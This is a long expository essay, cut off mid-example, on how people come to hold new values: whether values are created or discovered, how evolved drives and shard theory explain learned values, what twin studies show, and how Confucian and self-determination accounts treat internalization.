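# How People Come to Hold Values They Did Not Start With: Creation and Discovery

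## What it means to create or to discover a value

A newborn gets hungry, turns away from pain and looks at faces more than at most other things, but it has none of the principles, ambitions or causes that most adults have. Philosophers and psychologists both study how people acquire these, and writers in both fields disagree about whether a person who arrives at a new value creates it or finds something that was already in them. *To Discover or to Create* (Schlegel, Vess and Arndt, 2012) compares discovery to the work of scientists and explorers, who find what already exists, and creation to that of artists and inventors, who make what has never existed before. It traces the idea of discovery to Aristotle and to humanistic psychologists such as Carl Rogers, and the idea of creation to existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre.

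Jean Hampton (1993), in *Selflessness and the Loss of Self*, retold a newspaper story that looks like the discovery of a value. A teenager wanted to be a clown. His parents thought this wrong for someone of his background and abilities, so he went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with computers in Silicon Valley, took a business degree and ended up in a highly paid job at a Wall Street investment bank. One day he realised that if he stayed, he would near death without having gone to clown school. He quit and went. Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, quotes the passage and remarks on how little the man had to learn. He had wanted this since his teens and only had to claim it. Hampton herself uses the language of both creation and discovery, writing that the man "struggled to author himself" and that in the end he "reclaimed himself".

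Hampton does not name him in the passage, but he was very probably Gary Isaacs, whose story the Roanoke Times ran in March 1991 in an Associated Press report, *He Is a Rocket Scientist*. Some details differ. In the report, Isaacs was already at MIT when he applied to clown college, and his Californian job was with TRW's defence and space group.

The case helps to distinguish four terms. A desire is any pull towards having or doing something, and it may pass within an hour, as when a trader wants to be somewhere else on a bad afternoon. A value is a lasting concern that a person treats as a guide to action and feeling. Isaacs's wish counts as a value if it lasted through his twenties and he took it as a reason to regret his life and change it. An explicit value is one that its holder can state and use in deliberation, as Isaacs could by the morning of his resolution at the latest. A final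 end is something a person wants for its own sake and not only as a means. Clowning seems to have been a final end for Isaacs, but according to Hampton, he took the business degree because he thought things might go better with it.

A person who has a desire or value may also endorse it, which means approving, on reflection, of having it and of being moved by it. Callard illustrates this with two drug addicts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. Both want the drug, but one approves of his addiction and the other rejects his impulse. Isaacs may have kept wanting to be a clown during his Wall Street years while thinking the wish childish. If so, he already had the desire on the morning he woke up, and only the endorsement was new. The question of whether he discovered or created something then has one answer for the desire and another for the endorsement.

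### Attitude and worth

To discover something is to become aware of what was already there, while to create something is to bring about what nothing beforehand had settled. People use the word "value" both for a person's attitude of caring about something and for the goodness or importance of the thing itself, which is better called its worth. So one can ask whether the person had the attitude before they noticed it, and whether the thing had worth before anyone valued it, and answering one question does not answer the other.

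| | The worth was there before anyone valued the thing | The worth came about through people's valuing it |
|---|---|---|
| **The attitude was there before the person noticed it** | A man who has quarrelled with his sister for years realises, when she falls ill, that he has cared about her all along. She mattered whether or not he cared. | A woman clearing out a drawer finds that she cannot part with her grandfather's broken watch, and that she has felt this way for years. The watch matters only because the family treasured it. |
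| **The attitude is new** | An adult with no feeling for music takes classes and comes to love string quartets. The quartets were beautiful before he could hear that they were. | Two neighbours invent a yearly race round the village pond and come to care about winning it. Winning had no importance until they began. |

People often overlook the case of the string quartets. Callard describes how someone comes to appreciate classical music: a performance moves her, she goes back for more, and years later she can say that at the start she had little idea what was valuable in it. A search through her feelings before that first concert would not have turned up a love of music, because there was none. The attitude is therefore a new one, and her own efforts helped to bring it about. But she would not describe herself as having decided that the music was good. By her own account she learned that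 it was, in much the way that people learn other things. She created an attitude and discovered a worth. (How anyone can be the author of a value that does not follow from the values they already have is a puzzle in its own right, and the main subject of Callard's chapter.)

The right-hand column is more open to dispute. The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Callard quotes at length, held that a person who embraces a goal creates new ways to succeed and fail, and with them new reasons. Someone might answer that the race round the pond gets its importance only from friendship and play, which were already good. Others hold that all worth depends on valuers, and would move the sister and the quartets into the right-hand column too. One can find out whether an attitude existed earlier without taking a side.

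Ordinary opinion leans towards discovery without ruling out creation. Schlegel and colleagues asked 311 American undergraduates how far they agreed that the "true self" is something people discover, and that it is something people must create. On a six-point scale, discovery averaged 4.81 and creation 3.62. The students did not treat the two views as rivals, since those who agreed more with one also tended, slightly, to agree more with the other (a correlation of 0.17). A correlation that small could come from a habit of agreeing with questionnaires, and the items concerned the self, not particular values.

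### Three tests of discovery

Evidence can help show whether a person already had an attitude before they noticed it, because this is a fact about their past. Three questions are useful, though none is decisive: whether the concern affected their feelings, attention or conduct before they noticed it, whether they would have come to the same value if their life had gone differently, and whether they could have been wrong about it.

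Isaacs's early life contains strong traces of the value. As a boy in New York and New Jersey he taught himself to juggle, to ride a unicycle and to throw food high in the air and catch it in his mouth. Early in his time at MIT he applied to the Ringling Brothers clown college, which accepted him, but his parents told him he could not go. The application is the best evidence because it is something he did at the time, not a feeling he recalled afterwards. Since he already knew what he wanted as a student, Hampton's "reclaimed" fits a little better than "discovery".

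Most people have no such application on file and have to rely on memory. Bench, Schlegel and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking About Change in the Self and Others*, give a reason for caution. They asked 186 psychology students at Texas A&M University to write about a change for the better or for the worse, in themselves or in a close friend, and then to rate how far the change came from that person discovering who they were inside. Changes for the better averaged 5.60 on a seven-point scale and changes for the worse 3.80. It made no significant difference whether students wrote about themselves or a friend. In an earlier study by the same team, readers who knew none of the people described also linked a change being good to its being a discovery. Bench and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have found a new side of themselves then search their past for evidence that they were like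 this all along. They did not test that step, and all their writers were students at one American university who picked their own examples. But if Isaacs had been happy on the trading floor, he could have pointed to his bachelor's degree in mathematics as the early sign of who he really was.

Genuine traces can also fit more than one value. MIT News (2005) profiled a new student, Stein Sharpe, who had performed with a travelling circus and regularly juggled fire. He meant to keep juggling as a hobby and said, "I would not want that for my career." Yet on childhood evidence alone, he looks at least as likely as Isaacs to become a clown.

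The blogger tsvibt raises a harder problem in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* A person notices that some subject keeps catching their attention and concludes that it must be important to them. Part of them may already have wanted something to do with the subject, and they are now respecting that want. Or they may have read into their own behaviour a goal that was never there, and are now adopting it. The evidence is the same in both cases, and tsvibt asks, but does not answer, what would distinguish a fictitious goal from one that was real but tacit.

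The test of different life paths concerns what would have happened if things had gone otherwise. Isaacs's life comes close to a trial of this test, because his parents, degrees and salary all pushed him toward other work for more than a decade and he still went to clown college. But he lived only one life, and if he had enjoyed banking a little more, he might never have had that morning. His wish at MIT would still have been just as real. A person can therefore discover a value even if it would have stayed hidden on many other paths.

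The opposite mistake is probably more common: people see that different lives lead to the same value and infer that the value was already in each person. Children in a football town mostly grow up caring about football, whatever else happens to them, and the town's influence is enough to explain this. People may also come to share a value because the thing they value is good. If people from every background who give string quartets a fair hearing come to love them, that is some evidence that the quartets are good, but very little evidence about what the listeners were already disposed to love.

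Whether Isaacs discovered the value or created it also depends a lot on the age at which we imagine his possible lives diverging. If they diverge when he is eighteen, many of them may lead back to the circus, but if they diverge at his birth, some include childhoods in which he never hears of one. This is why Callard objects to Hampton's telling, which draws attention away from the years in which a person learns to see value in clowning. By his twenties the value was there for him to discover, but in his infancy it was not, and he may have helped create it as a boy when he learned to juggle.

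If an attitude exists before anyone notices it, its owner can miss it or misread it. Isaacs seems to have misread his own for years, since he kept looking for satisfaction in the next degree and the next job. He could also have been wrong to think he wanted to be a clown. He told himself that morning that one day he would be near death and would never have gone to clown college, but a person can want very much to have done something without wanting to do it for thirty years. He also said that he had not had fun in ages, which fits ordinary weariness with trading about as well as it fits a love of clowning. By the time of the report he had graduated, had found the training extremely hard and was still looking for a full-time clown job. A few seasons of work might have shown him whether he wanted to be a clown, and if they could have, there was a fact about his attitude for him to get right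 or wrong.

The possibility of error is too broad a test of discovery, though, because people can be wrong today about an attitude they chose to form last year. A man who resolved in January to put his family first may sincerely say in June that he does, while his diary is full of late meetings. His error shows that an attitude is distinct from the person's opinion of it, but not when the attitude began. Some errors are also about what something is worth rather than about the person's attitude. If Isaacs had decided after a season that clowning was a waste of his gifts, he would have changed his mind about clowning without learning that he had never wanted it.

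### What an undecided person should do

Someone who is unsure what to care about can look inward, try things out, or simply decide, and the sensible choice depends on what there is to find. Looking inward is the right method when the person already has an attitude that pressure or habit has hidden. Isaacs already valued clowning, so he needed to stop doing what his parents preferred rather than learn to appreciate it.

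When something is worth valuing but a person does not yet value it, introspection will not reveal its worth, and the person may wrongly conclude that it is not for them. They have to experience it, usually with help. Callard points out that the banker needed no teachers or mentors because he knew from the start what he wanted, whereas people who are still acquiring a value rely on others who already have it.

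If a person feels equally drawn to two careers and finds them equally good, further searching and sampling may never give her a reason to prefer one, and she will have to choose. Deciding may not be enough either. Callard gives the example of a woman who concludes from her feminist commitments that she ought to value a kind of political activism for which she feels no enthusiasm. She has changed her judgement of what she ought to value, but she does not yet value it.

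An undecided person does not know which of these situations they are in, and assuming discovery has drawbacks. *Implicit Theories of Interest* (O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton, 2018) reports five studies comparing people who think interests are relatively fixed and waiting to be found with people who think interests develop. The fixed view was more likely to dampen curiosity about areas outside a person's existing interests, whether the researchers induced the view or only measured it. People who held it were also more likely to expect boundless motivation once they had found their passion, and less likely to foresee difficulties. *Do You Discover Your Passion, or Cultivate It?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how participants who had become interested in black holes then read a denser article on the subject. Those with the fixed view were more likely to lose interest,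 and the gap was widest among people who found the article hard. Nobody yet knows whether changing such beliefs has lasting effects. An interest in black holes is also less significant than a value, and the experiments concern what people believe about interests, not where interests come from.

In the first of Bench and colleagues' studies, however, students who saw a change as a discovery also reported higher self-esteem and more meaning in life. This was a correlation, though how good they thought the change was did not explain it. Schlegel and colleagues tried to induce the idea by having people write about how they had discovered or created their true selves. The discovery group reported more meaning in one study but not in the next.

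Most undecided people have reason to try things out, since doing so can reveal an attachment they already had or create a new one. The drawback is that they may be unable to tell afterwards which happened. For example, a student who goes to clown college to find out whether they love clowning may come to love it because of the year they spend there.

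## How evolved drives give rise to learned values

Gary Isaacs learned to love clowning, but like everyone, he started with inherited drives, feelings and biases of attention. These evolved starting points are present before any explicit value and are not yet values themselves. They include bodily drives such as hunger and thirst, social feelings such as comfort at being held, and a tendency to look at some things more than others. Some change as the body matures, as sex drive does at puberty.

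### What genes can and cannot supply

Genes connect the eye to the brain in much the same way in everyone. Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that they could therefore wire up a simple detector for cute faces and link it to pleasure. He thinks genes could not link the thought of death to a feeling in the same way. Children learn that concept from experience, at different ages and in different forms, and the brain cells that encode it probably differ from one person to the next. Genes would have to specify a connection to those cells before anything had determined which cells they would be.

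Honest remarks also share no pattern of light or sound that sets them apart from other remarks. To recognise an honest remark, a child has to understand that other people have beliefs, that words can give them false beliefs, and that a speaker may intend this.

Turner doubts that each concept settles in roughly the same part of everybody's brain, where an inherited circuit could find it, because people blind from birth develop a very different layout. If concern for others depended on a circuit that checked one fixed place for the concept of a person, blind people should lack some of that concern, and he sees no reason to think they do. He first put the chance that evolution had found some way round the problem at under 4%, then raised it to 8% after a conversation with a colleague, and later lowered it to 3%.

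Commenters on his essay pointed out that genes can shape values through more than sights and sounds. Animals regulated their food, safety and mating long before they had large brains, and a brain can sense the state of those older systems. Genes can make hunger unpleasant and leave the brain to learn which objects are food. Another commenter cited imprinting. A gosling inherits a rough tendency to follow a large moving thing it sees soon after hatching, normally its mother, and what it learns about her then guides its following. Some goslings have followed people instead. In both examples, genes direct an animal towards something fairly complex, but the animal has to learn what that thing is.

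### Snakes and flowers

Fear of snakes shows how an inherited bias and experience can combine. Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories often show little fear of snakes, while those raised in the wild are terrified of them. In *Observational Conditioning of Snake Fear in Rhesus Monkeys*, Susan Mineka and colleagues (1984) let six young monkeys that did not fear snakes watch their wild-reared parents react to snakes with alarm. Five of the six quickly developed an intense fear of snakes, which they still had three months later.

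In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Michael Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that seemed to frighten another monkey. They edited videotapes so that a frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, some flowers or a toy rabbit. Other monkeys each watched one of the four tapes over 12 sessions. They learned to fear the snake and the crocodile but not the flowers or the rabbit.

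In a follow-up, *Selective Associations in the Observational Conditioning of Fear in Rhesus Monkeys* (1990), Cook and Mineka showed each monkey both snakes and flowers. Monkeys that saw another monkey fear the snakes and ignore the flowers came to fear snakes, but those that saw the reverse came to fear neither. When the same images were cues in problems solved for food, monkeys learned about equally fast with either, so the flowers were not simply harder to notice or remember.

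Human infants show something similar. Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache's *Superior Detection of Threat-Relevant Stimuli in Infancy* (2010) found that babies of 8 to 14 months turned to look at pictures of snakes faster than at pictures of flowers. The babies were not necessarily afraid. Their earlier paper, *The Narrow Fellow in the Grass* (2009), found that babies of 9 to 10 months reacted no differently to films of snakes than to films of other animals. But babies of 7 to 18 months looked longer at the snake films when they heard a frightened voice than a happy one. The effect disappeared with still photographs, so movement seems to matter.

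One of Turner's commenters suggests that the bias is only in attention, and that we have more chances to learn to fear snake-like shapes because we notice them more. The infants' quick glances fit this. The monkeys' results on the food problems fit it less well, because an animal that paid more attention to snakes should have learned faster whenever a snake was the cue. On either view, the animals inherit a readiness to learn the fear, not the fear itself. People with that readiness can still come to feel very differently about snakes, since those who grow up to keep pythons presumably had it too.

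### From a friend's smile to friendship

A fear of snakes is also much simpler than a value such as loyalty or friendship. In 2022, the AI researchers Turner and Quintin Pope published shard theory, an attempt to describe the whole path from drive to value. They hoped that knowing how people acquire values would help in designing AI systems. They assume that the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is close to random at birth, that the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next, and that inherited circuits produce a reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it. The theory is speculative. Turner and Pope set it out on an online forum, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

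A shard is a tendency, built up by past rewards, that influences a person's decisions in situations like those where the rewards occurred. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses friendship as an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuits respond, which strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The next time the friend is nearby, the person is a little more likely to seek their company.

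Suppose a girl called Maya finds smiling faces pleasant as a baby. When she babbles at her father and he smiles, the reward makes her more likely to babble again. At nursery, a boy called Tom laughs whenever she pulls a face, and before long she heads for him as soon as she sees him. This tendency depends on her surroundings, so she shows no sign of missing Tom when he is out of sight.

By the age of five, Maya can think about Tom when he is not there, and the thought is now enough to set off the tendency, so she asks to go to his house. Her other tendencies, such as a liking for cake and a dislike of scoldings, begin to affect her plans too. Pope and Turner describe this as a kind of bidding, in which each tendency, or shard, makes some plans more appealing and others less. Sharing a cake with Tom appeals to both her liking for cake and her tendency to seek him out. Her liking for cake also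 favours eating the whole cake before he arrives, but her dislike of scoldings counts against it.

At ten, Maya can see further ahead. Telling Tom's secret would get her a laugh, but she keeps it because she can foresee losing him. Because she likes him, she now avoids situations that would end the friendship and seeks ones that strengthen it. By thirty she has the words "friend" and "loyal", and she will sit beside Tom's hospital bed on an evening when his company gives her no pleasure. Her early response to smiles has developed into an explicit value, loyalty, which she defends in arguments about how people should live.

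In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope says he thinks that adults' values affect which plans occur to them, as well as how they rank those plans. Someone whose mother is in a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her out, and is unlikely even to consider getting her out by killing her. Pope also thinks that other people's reactions help determine which tendencies a person endorses. For example, most people want to remain good people, but few would mind a pill that made them better at one programming language than another. On this view, Maya endorses her loyalty partly because others have praised it, while no one has praised her tendency to save effort.

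In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists call conditioning, in which an animal or person learns to link a situation with what follows from it. But ErisApprentice also objects that the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local than Pope and Turner suppose. For example, if Maya learns from a single sentence that Tom has been stealing from her for years, her feelings may change at once in every setting where she used to enjoy his company. Rewards that strengthened one thought at a time do not obviously explain such a change.

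It is also uncertain whether the theory explains values or only wants. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who shares much of Pope and Turner's picture of the brain, says in a comment on Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022) that he would call the things they describe "desires". A long history of rewards can explain why Maya is drawn to Tom. It is less clear why she feels she has let him down when she forgets his birthday, or why she thinks she would be a worse person if she stopped caring. Praise and blame from others may account for these reactions, but the theory explains much less about how.

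### When a means becomes an end

Maya at first sought Tom out for his laughter and later cared about him even when he didn't laugh, so a means had become a final end. The psychologist Gordon Allport described this kind of change in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued that an adult's motives grow out of earlier ones but come to work independently of them, just as a grown tree no longer feeds on the seed it came from.

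One of Allport's examples is a former sailor who longs for the sea. The man may first have gone to sea only to earn a living, so that he associated ships and salt water with food and wages. Now he is a rich banker and no longer needs the sea for his living, but his longing is as strong as ever and may even have grown. Allport thought that psychologists who traced every adult motive back to a bodily need could not explain this.

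Shard theory offers one possible mechanism. If the sailor's pay strengthened the thoughts that led to it, thoughts of ships and harbours became attractive in themselves. He would not need to recall his wages to feel this attraction, and it could outlast his need for money.

Allport had some evidence from animals. When an experimenter painted rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid that dries to a film, the rats scratched to remove it and kept scratching long after the irritation had gone. But a habit can persist without being a final end, and the rats need not have cared about scratching. The banker's case also has other possible explanations. The sea may have given him excitement and companionship from the start, in which case he misses rewards he always wanted, and no means has become an end. Or he may be restless for some other reason and wrongly remember having loved the sea.

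To show that a motive had become independent, we would have to remove every reward that might be sustaining it and see whether it lasted, which is hardly ever possible in a human life. Allport's idea is still useful for the question of discovery, because it gives us a reason not to assume that a value's origin reveals its true object. Even if the banker first went to sea for the wages, money may not be what he really wants now.

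### What twins have in common

If people build their values out of experience, one might expect children who grow up in the same home to end up with similar ones, and genes to make little difference. Researchers test this by comparing identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin share their surroundings to the same degree, any extra similarity between identical twins should come from genes. The heritability of a trait, the proportion of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, is then roughly twice the gap between the two correlations:

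heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If identical twins correlate at 0.40 on some value and fraternal twins at 0.25, the heritability is 0.30. The twins' shared surroundings account for another 0.10, the rest of the identical twins' correlation. The remaining 0.60 comes from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error.

Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, applied this method to 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins, 62 of them identical. Each child sorted 20 cartoon pictures of actions, such as helping others, by how important each action was in the child's own life. Heritability was 29% for values concerning the good of others, 47% for power and achievement, 31% for tradition, security and conformity, and zero for openness to change, which covers independence and excitement. Shared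 surroundings accounted for 19% of the differences in openness and none in the other three groups of values.

Other studies have found broadly similar results. Knafo and Spinath questioned 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 for *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, and found that genes had a moderate influence. In *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of values. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but leaving out the other estimates makes the influence of genes look more consistent than it was. Shared surroundings generally had weaker effects than genes, and experiences that the twins did not share influenced every value.

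Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks findings like these count against shard theory. In *The heritability of human values* he argues that the theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate, shaped nearly entirely by upbringing and culture. He also rejects Turner's argument about genes and concepts. Genes build hearts and spines without first having to locate a finished heart or spine, and he thinks evolution can shape complex motives the same way, by keeping genetic variants that happen to produce useful motives.

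Pope replied that the theory is about how genes influence values and does not deny that they do. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the differences between people, in values as in other traits. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes explains how this could work. People inherit slightly different reward circuits, so they enjoy different things. Over the years they try different jobs, places and friends, and they tend to settle into whatever suits them. Two people with the same genes may therefore arrive at similar values even though each had to learn them. I think the reply succeeds on this point, because a value can be both learned and heritable.

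 Genes can influence which values a person is likely to learn without containing any of those values.

Byrnes also expects heritability to rise with age, because children have had less chance to find what suits them. In a comment on Miller's essay, he imagines a girl, Alice, whose inherited rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing but who never meets such ideas in her sheltered childhood. She first encounters them as an adult and takes to them. The evidence is mixed. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study in which the heritability of religious values rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood. But *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, a study of twins and their families, found no such rise for authoritarian attitudes. Adults differed from one another more than adolescents did, but the increase came from surroundings that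 twins share with each other and not with their other siblings. Parents also seemed to pass on authoritarian attitudes by means other than genes.

The percentages are uncertain. If parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the standard method counts some of the effect of that treatment as genetic. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that estimates from twins are almost always higher than estimates from studies that measure people's DNA directly. For behavioural problems, the twin estimate is 58% and the DNA estimate is 6%.

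Even a reliable figure would describe differences between people, not the make-up of any one person, so a heritability of 29% does not mean that genes supplied 29% of a child's concern for others. A value can also depend on inheritance even if its heritability is zero. For example, almost every baby takes pleasure in company, so this pleasure may be essential to friendship and still explain very little about why some people value friendship more than others.

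The Israeli figures also show that inheritance leaves much of the variation in concern for others unexplained. If genes account for 29% of that variation and shared surroundings for none, identical twins should correlate at only about 0.29. Some of the difference between twins must come from the difficulty of measuring a seven-year-old's values with stickers. But many of these twins probably did care about different things, despite having the same genes, parents and birthday.

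Evolved starting points therefore make some values much more likely than others. A species that took no pleasure in company would probably never have come to value friendship, just as Cook and Mineka's monkeys never came to fear flowers. Yet the same pleasure in company could have led Maya to loyalty towards one friend, to a love of large parties or to life in a religious community. She did not inherit her loyalty, and she did not choose it either, since it grew out of thousands of small rewards that she mostly never noticed. (The philosopher Sharon Street draws on evolution's influence over our values to argue about whether worth is independent of us, which is a separate question.)

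Like Isaacs's love of clowning, Maya's loyalty did not exist in infancy but was there for her to discover as an adult. Her actions had unintentionally helped create it.

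## How people take over the values of others

Maya's loyalty to Tom grew mostly out of unplanned rewards, but people also teach children values on purpose. Her parents told her to be honest long before she could see why it mattered. Chinese philosophers argued more than two thousand years ago about whether such teaching helps something in the child to grow or adds something that was missing.

### Sprouts and warped wood

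Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, thought that goodness grows. In *The Book of Mencius* he claims that everybody has a heart that cannot stand to see others suffer. He argues that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm. In the translation quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi's Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018), he rules out three selfish explanations for this alarm: wanting to please the child's parents, to win a good name among the neighbours, or to avoid the sound of the child's cries.

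Mencius treats this compassion as the sprout of benevolence, and shame, deference and a sense of right and wrong as the sprouts of three other virtues. In the version given by Warp, Weft, and Way's *Episode 9 of This Is the Way*, he ends the passage by saying that people who "fill out" all four can care for everyone within the Four Seas, while those who do not cannot even serve their own parents. Feeling alarm is therefore only a beginning. Warp, Weft, and Way's *Ability and cultivation in Mencius 2A/6* suggests that the motive is already complete and that the onlooker still has to learn to act on it.

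Xunzi, a Confucian of the following century, thought that people have to make themselves good. In the chapter on human nature in *Selections From Xunzi*, he argues that people are born with fears, hatreds, appetites and a love of profit, and that if they simply follow these, they end up fighting and robbing one another. Just as warped wood has to be steamed and forced straight, he argues, people need teachers, rituals and moral principles, which the ancient kings created because they detested disorder. In a translation that Buckingham quotes in *Xunzi on Crafting Ourselves*, Xunzi calls goodness "a matter of deliberate effort".

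Mencius took people's ability to learn goodness as a sign that their nature is good. Xunzi replied that nature is what people cannot learn or acquire through effort, such as wanting to eat when hungry. A hungry man who lets an elder eat first acts against his feelings because he has learned that he should yield.

Mencius and Xunzi disagree less than their slogans suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Mencius called human nature good, he meant that everyone has the capacity to become good, and he accepted that many people never do. Xunzi also believed that people could become good. They still disagree about whether anything in an untaught child favours goodness, and neither of their examples settles it. The adult by the well has had years of teaching, so the alarm may be partly learned. The hungry man's appetite shows that one inborn feeling opposes yielding,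 but he may have others that favour it. Cook and Mineka's monkeys inherited a readiness to learn a fear of snakes, which suggests a position between Mencius's and Xunzi's.

Even Xunzi's kings did not start from nothing, since they already hated disorder when they invented the rituals. They may also have discovered something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* explains that he regarded particular rituals as human creations, but that scholars dispute whether he thought the same of the Way, the whole pattern of good living. He held that the Way has that status because it is good for people, and a king could invent a ceremony and then find out whether it was good for them.

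### Learning to enjoy what is noble

Aristotle thought people acquire virtues through habituation, becoming just by doing just things and brave by doing brave ones. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on Learning to be Good*, argues that practice also teaches people what is worth doing. On his account, someone can believe that an action is noble because they were told so, but they really learn it only when they come to love such actions for being noble, and so take pleasure in doing them. Smith (1988) summarises this reading as the view that a good upbringing supplies a certain kind of knowledge as well as good habits.

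When Maya owns up to breaking a cup, she is pleased by her father's approval. An honest adult may be glad simply to have been honest, but only someone who already cares about honesty can feel that. Practice could help Maya get from the first pleasure to the second by giving her repeated chances to notice something besides the approval, such as the fact that people believe her when it matters. Allport's sailor may have come to love the sea in a similar way while working for wages. But some children who behave well under supervision stop as soon as it ends, so practice alone is evidently not enough.

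### Four reasons for telling the truth

Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, set out self-determination theory, which describes internalization, the process by which a rule or goal first imposed by others becomes a person's own. They distinguish four forms of motivation, from the most controlled to the most autonomous. Maya's motivation for being honest could take each form in turn, though a real child need not go through them in order.

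At five, Maya admits to taking biscuits because her mother switches off the television when she lies. This is external regulation, in which other people's rewards and punishments control what a person does. Deci and Ryan expect behaviour learned this way to carry over badly to situations without those rewards and punishments. When Maya stays with a grandmother who never checks, she lies about the biscuits.

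By eight, Maya rewards and punishes herself. She feels guilty when she lies and proud of being a good girl when she doesn't, so she now tells the truth even to her grandmother. Deci and Ryan call this introjection and, borrowing from the psychotherapist Fritz Perls, compare it to swallowing a rule whole without digesting it. Maya still has no wish to be honest and feels the rule as a pressure.

At twelve, Maya lies to Tom, he finds out, and for a month he doesn't believe anything she tells him. She sees that trust depends on honesty, and she begins to tell the truth because she thinks trust is important. This is called identification, and it can still be confined to one part of her life. Maya is careful to be honest with Tom but lies cheerfully to her teachers.

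At twenty, Tom asks her to tell his employer that he was ill when he was not. Her honesty and her loyalty conflict. She decides that being loyal to Tom means going with him to face his employer, and she starts to notice how often she has lied to people she cared about less. Honesty has become integrated, in Deci and Ryan's term, because she has made it fit with her other values and her idea of who she is.

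Deci and Ryan class even this last form as extrinsic motivation, because the person acts for the sake of a result and not for the interest or enjoyment of the activity. That seems wrong for some honest people. A woman who tells her brother a painful truth may not enjoy it or expect any good to come of it, yet think she owes it to him. Honesty is a final end for her, and the theory has no obvious place for a final end that a person doesn't enjoy pursuing. Aristotle, as Burnyeat reads him, comes closer, though he would expect her to take some pleasure in having done the right thing.

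### What helps a value to take hold

Deci and Ryan hold that people have three innate psychological needs: competence (being able to do things well), relatedness (loving and being loved) and autonomy (acting by one's own will). Children take over the values of people they feel close to, as long as they understand the rule and can follow it. But closeness and competence alone, they argue, may produce only introjection. To integrate a value, the child also needs some freedom to examine it and, where necessary, change it.

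The best evidence that such conditions have an effect is an experiment in *Facilitating Internalization* (Deci, Eghrari and colleagues, 1994). Participants did a dull task, and the experiment varied whether they heard a good reason for doing it, whether the experimenter acknowledged that it was boring, and whether the instructions stressed choice or control. Participants then had free time in which they could carry on with the task or do something else. The reason, the acknowledgement and the emphasis on choice each led people to do more of the task in this free time and to report valuing and enjoying it more.

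When at least two of the conditions were present, the people who carried on most also tended to feel free and to value the task. When one or none was present, those who carried on most felt less free and enjoyed the task less, as one would expect if they had merely introjected the instruction. Caring about a dull task for part of an afternoon is much less than holding a value, but Deci and Ryan describe a study of medical students that comes closer. Students whose instructors gave them more autonomy took over more of the course's values, such as attention to patients' psychological and social circumstances, and the researchers could still see this in their behaviour six months after the course ended. However, the study did not assign instructors to be more or less controlling.

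It can be hard to tell from outside how far a child has internalized a value. Deci and Ryan cite a study of schoolchildren in which introjected and identified reasons for working both correlated with trying hard and with parents' belief that their child was motivated. Introjected reasons also correlated with anxiety and with coping badly after failure, while identified reasons correlated with enjoying school.

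Much larger analyses have found similar results. *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, by Joshua Howard and colleagues (2021), combined 344 samples, with 223,209 participants in all, to relate students' reasons for studying to 26 outcomes, including performance, persistence and well-being. More autonomous reasons were consistently associated with better outcomes. A companion analysis of 144 studies and more than 79,000 students, *Pathways to Student Motivation*, by Bureau, Howard and colleagues (2021), examined what predicts such reasons. A sense of competence was the strongest predictor, followed by autonomy and then relatedness. The Hechinger Report explains that competence here means a student's confidence that they can learn something, not that they already know it.

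That order doesn't quite fit Deci and Ryan's view that people need autonomy to turn a rule they have absorbed without endorsing into an integrated value. But the measure of motivation also included interest in the subject, and competence may matter more for interest than for values.

These correlations cannot show what causes what, however many students they cover. Children who do well at school may come to value it because they do well. Teachers may allow more freedom to pupils who are already keen. Parents who respect their children's choices also pass on their genes, and the twin studies give some evidence that genes affect what children come to value. Where students report both their motives and their well-being, a cheerful student may answer both sets of questions more positively. Deci and Ryan write that parents' support for autonomy "directly affected" how far children valued schoolwork,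 but the study they cite interviewed parents and then assessed their children, so it cannot establish that.

### When a score takes the place of a value

People also take over values from institutions, often in the form of a number. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes how this can go wrong. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. They enter a setting that offers a simple and usually quantified version of one of those values. They take on that version without adapting it, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

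Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by US News and World Report. Suppose Ana wants to study law, partly to help tenants in her home town and partly because she likes arguing. One school she visits runs a clinic for tenants. Then she looks at the rankings, which depend mostly on the grades and test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. The clinic doesn't improve the school's rank, and the school is seventy places below another that has accepted her.

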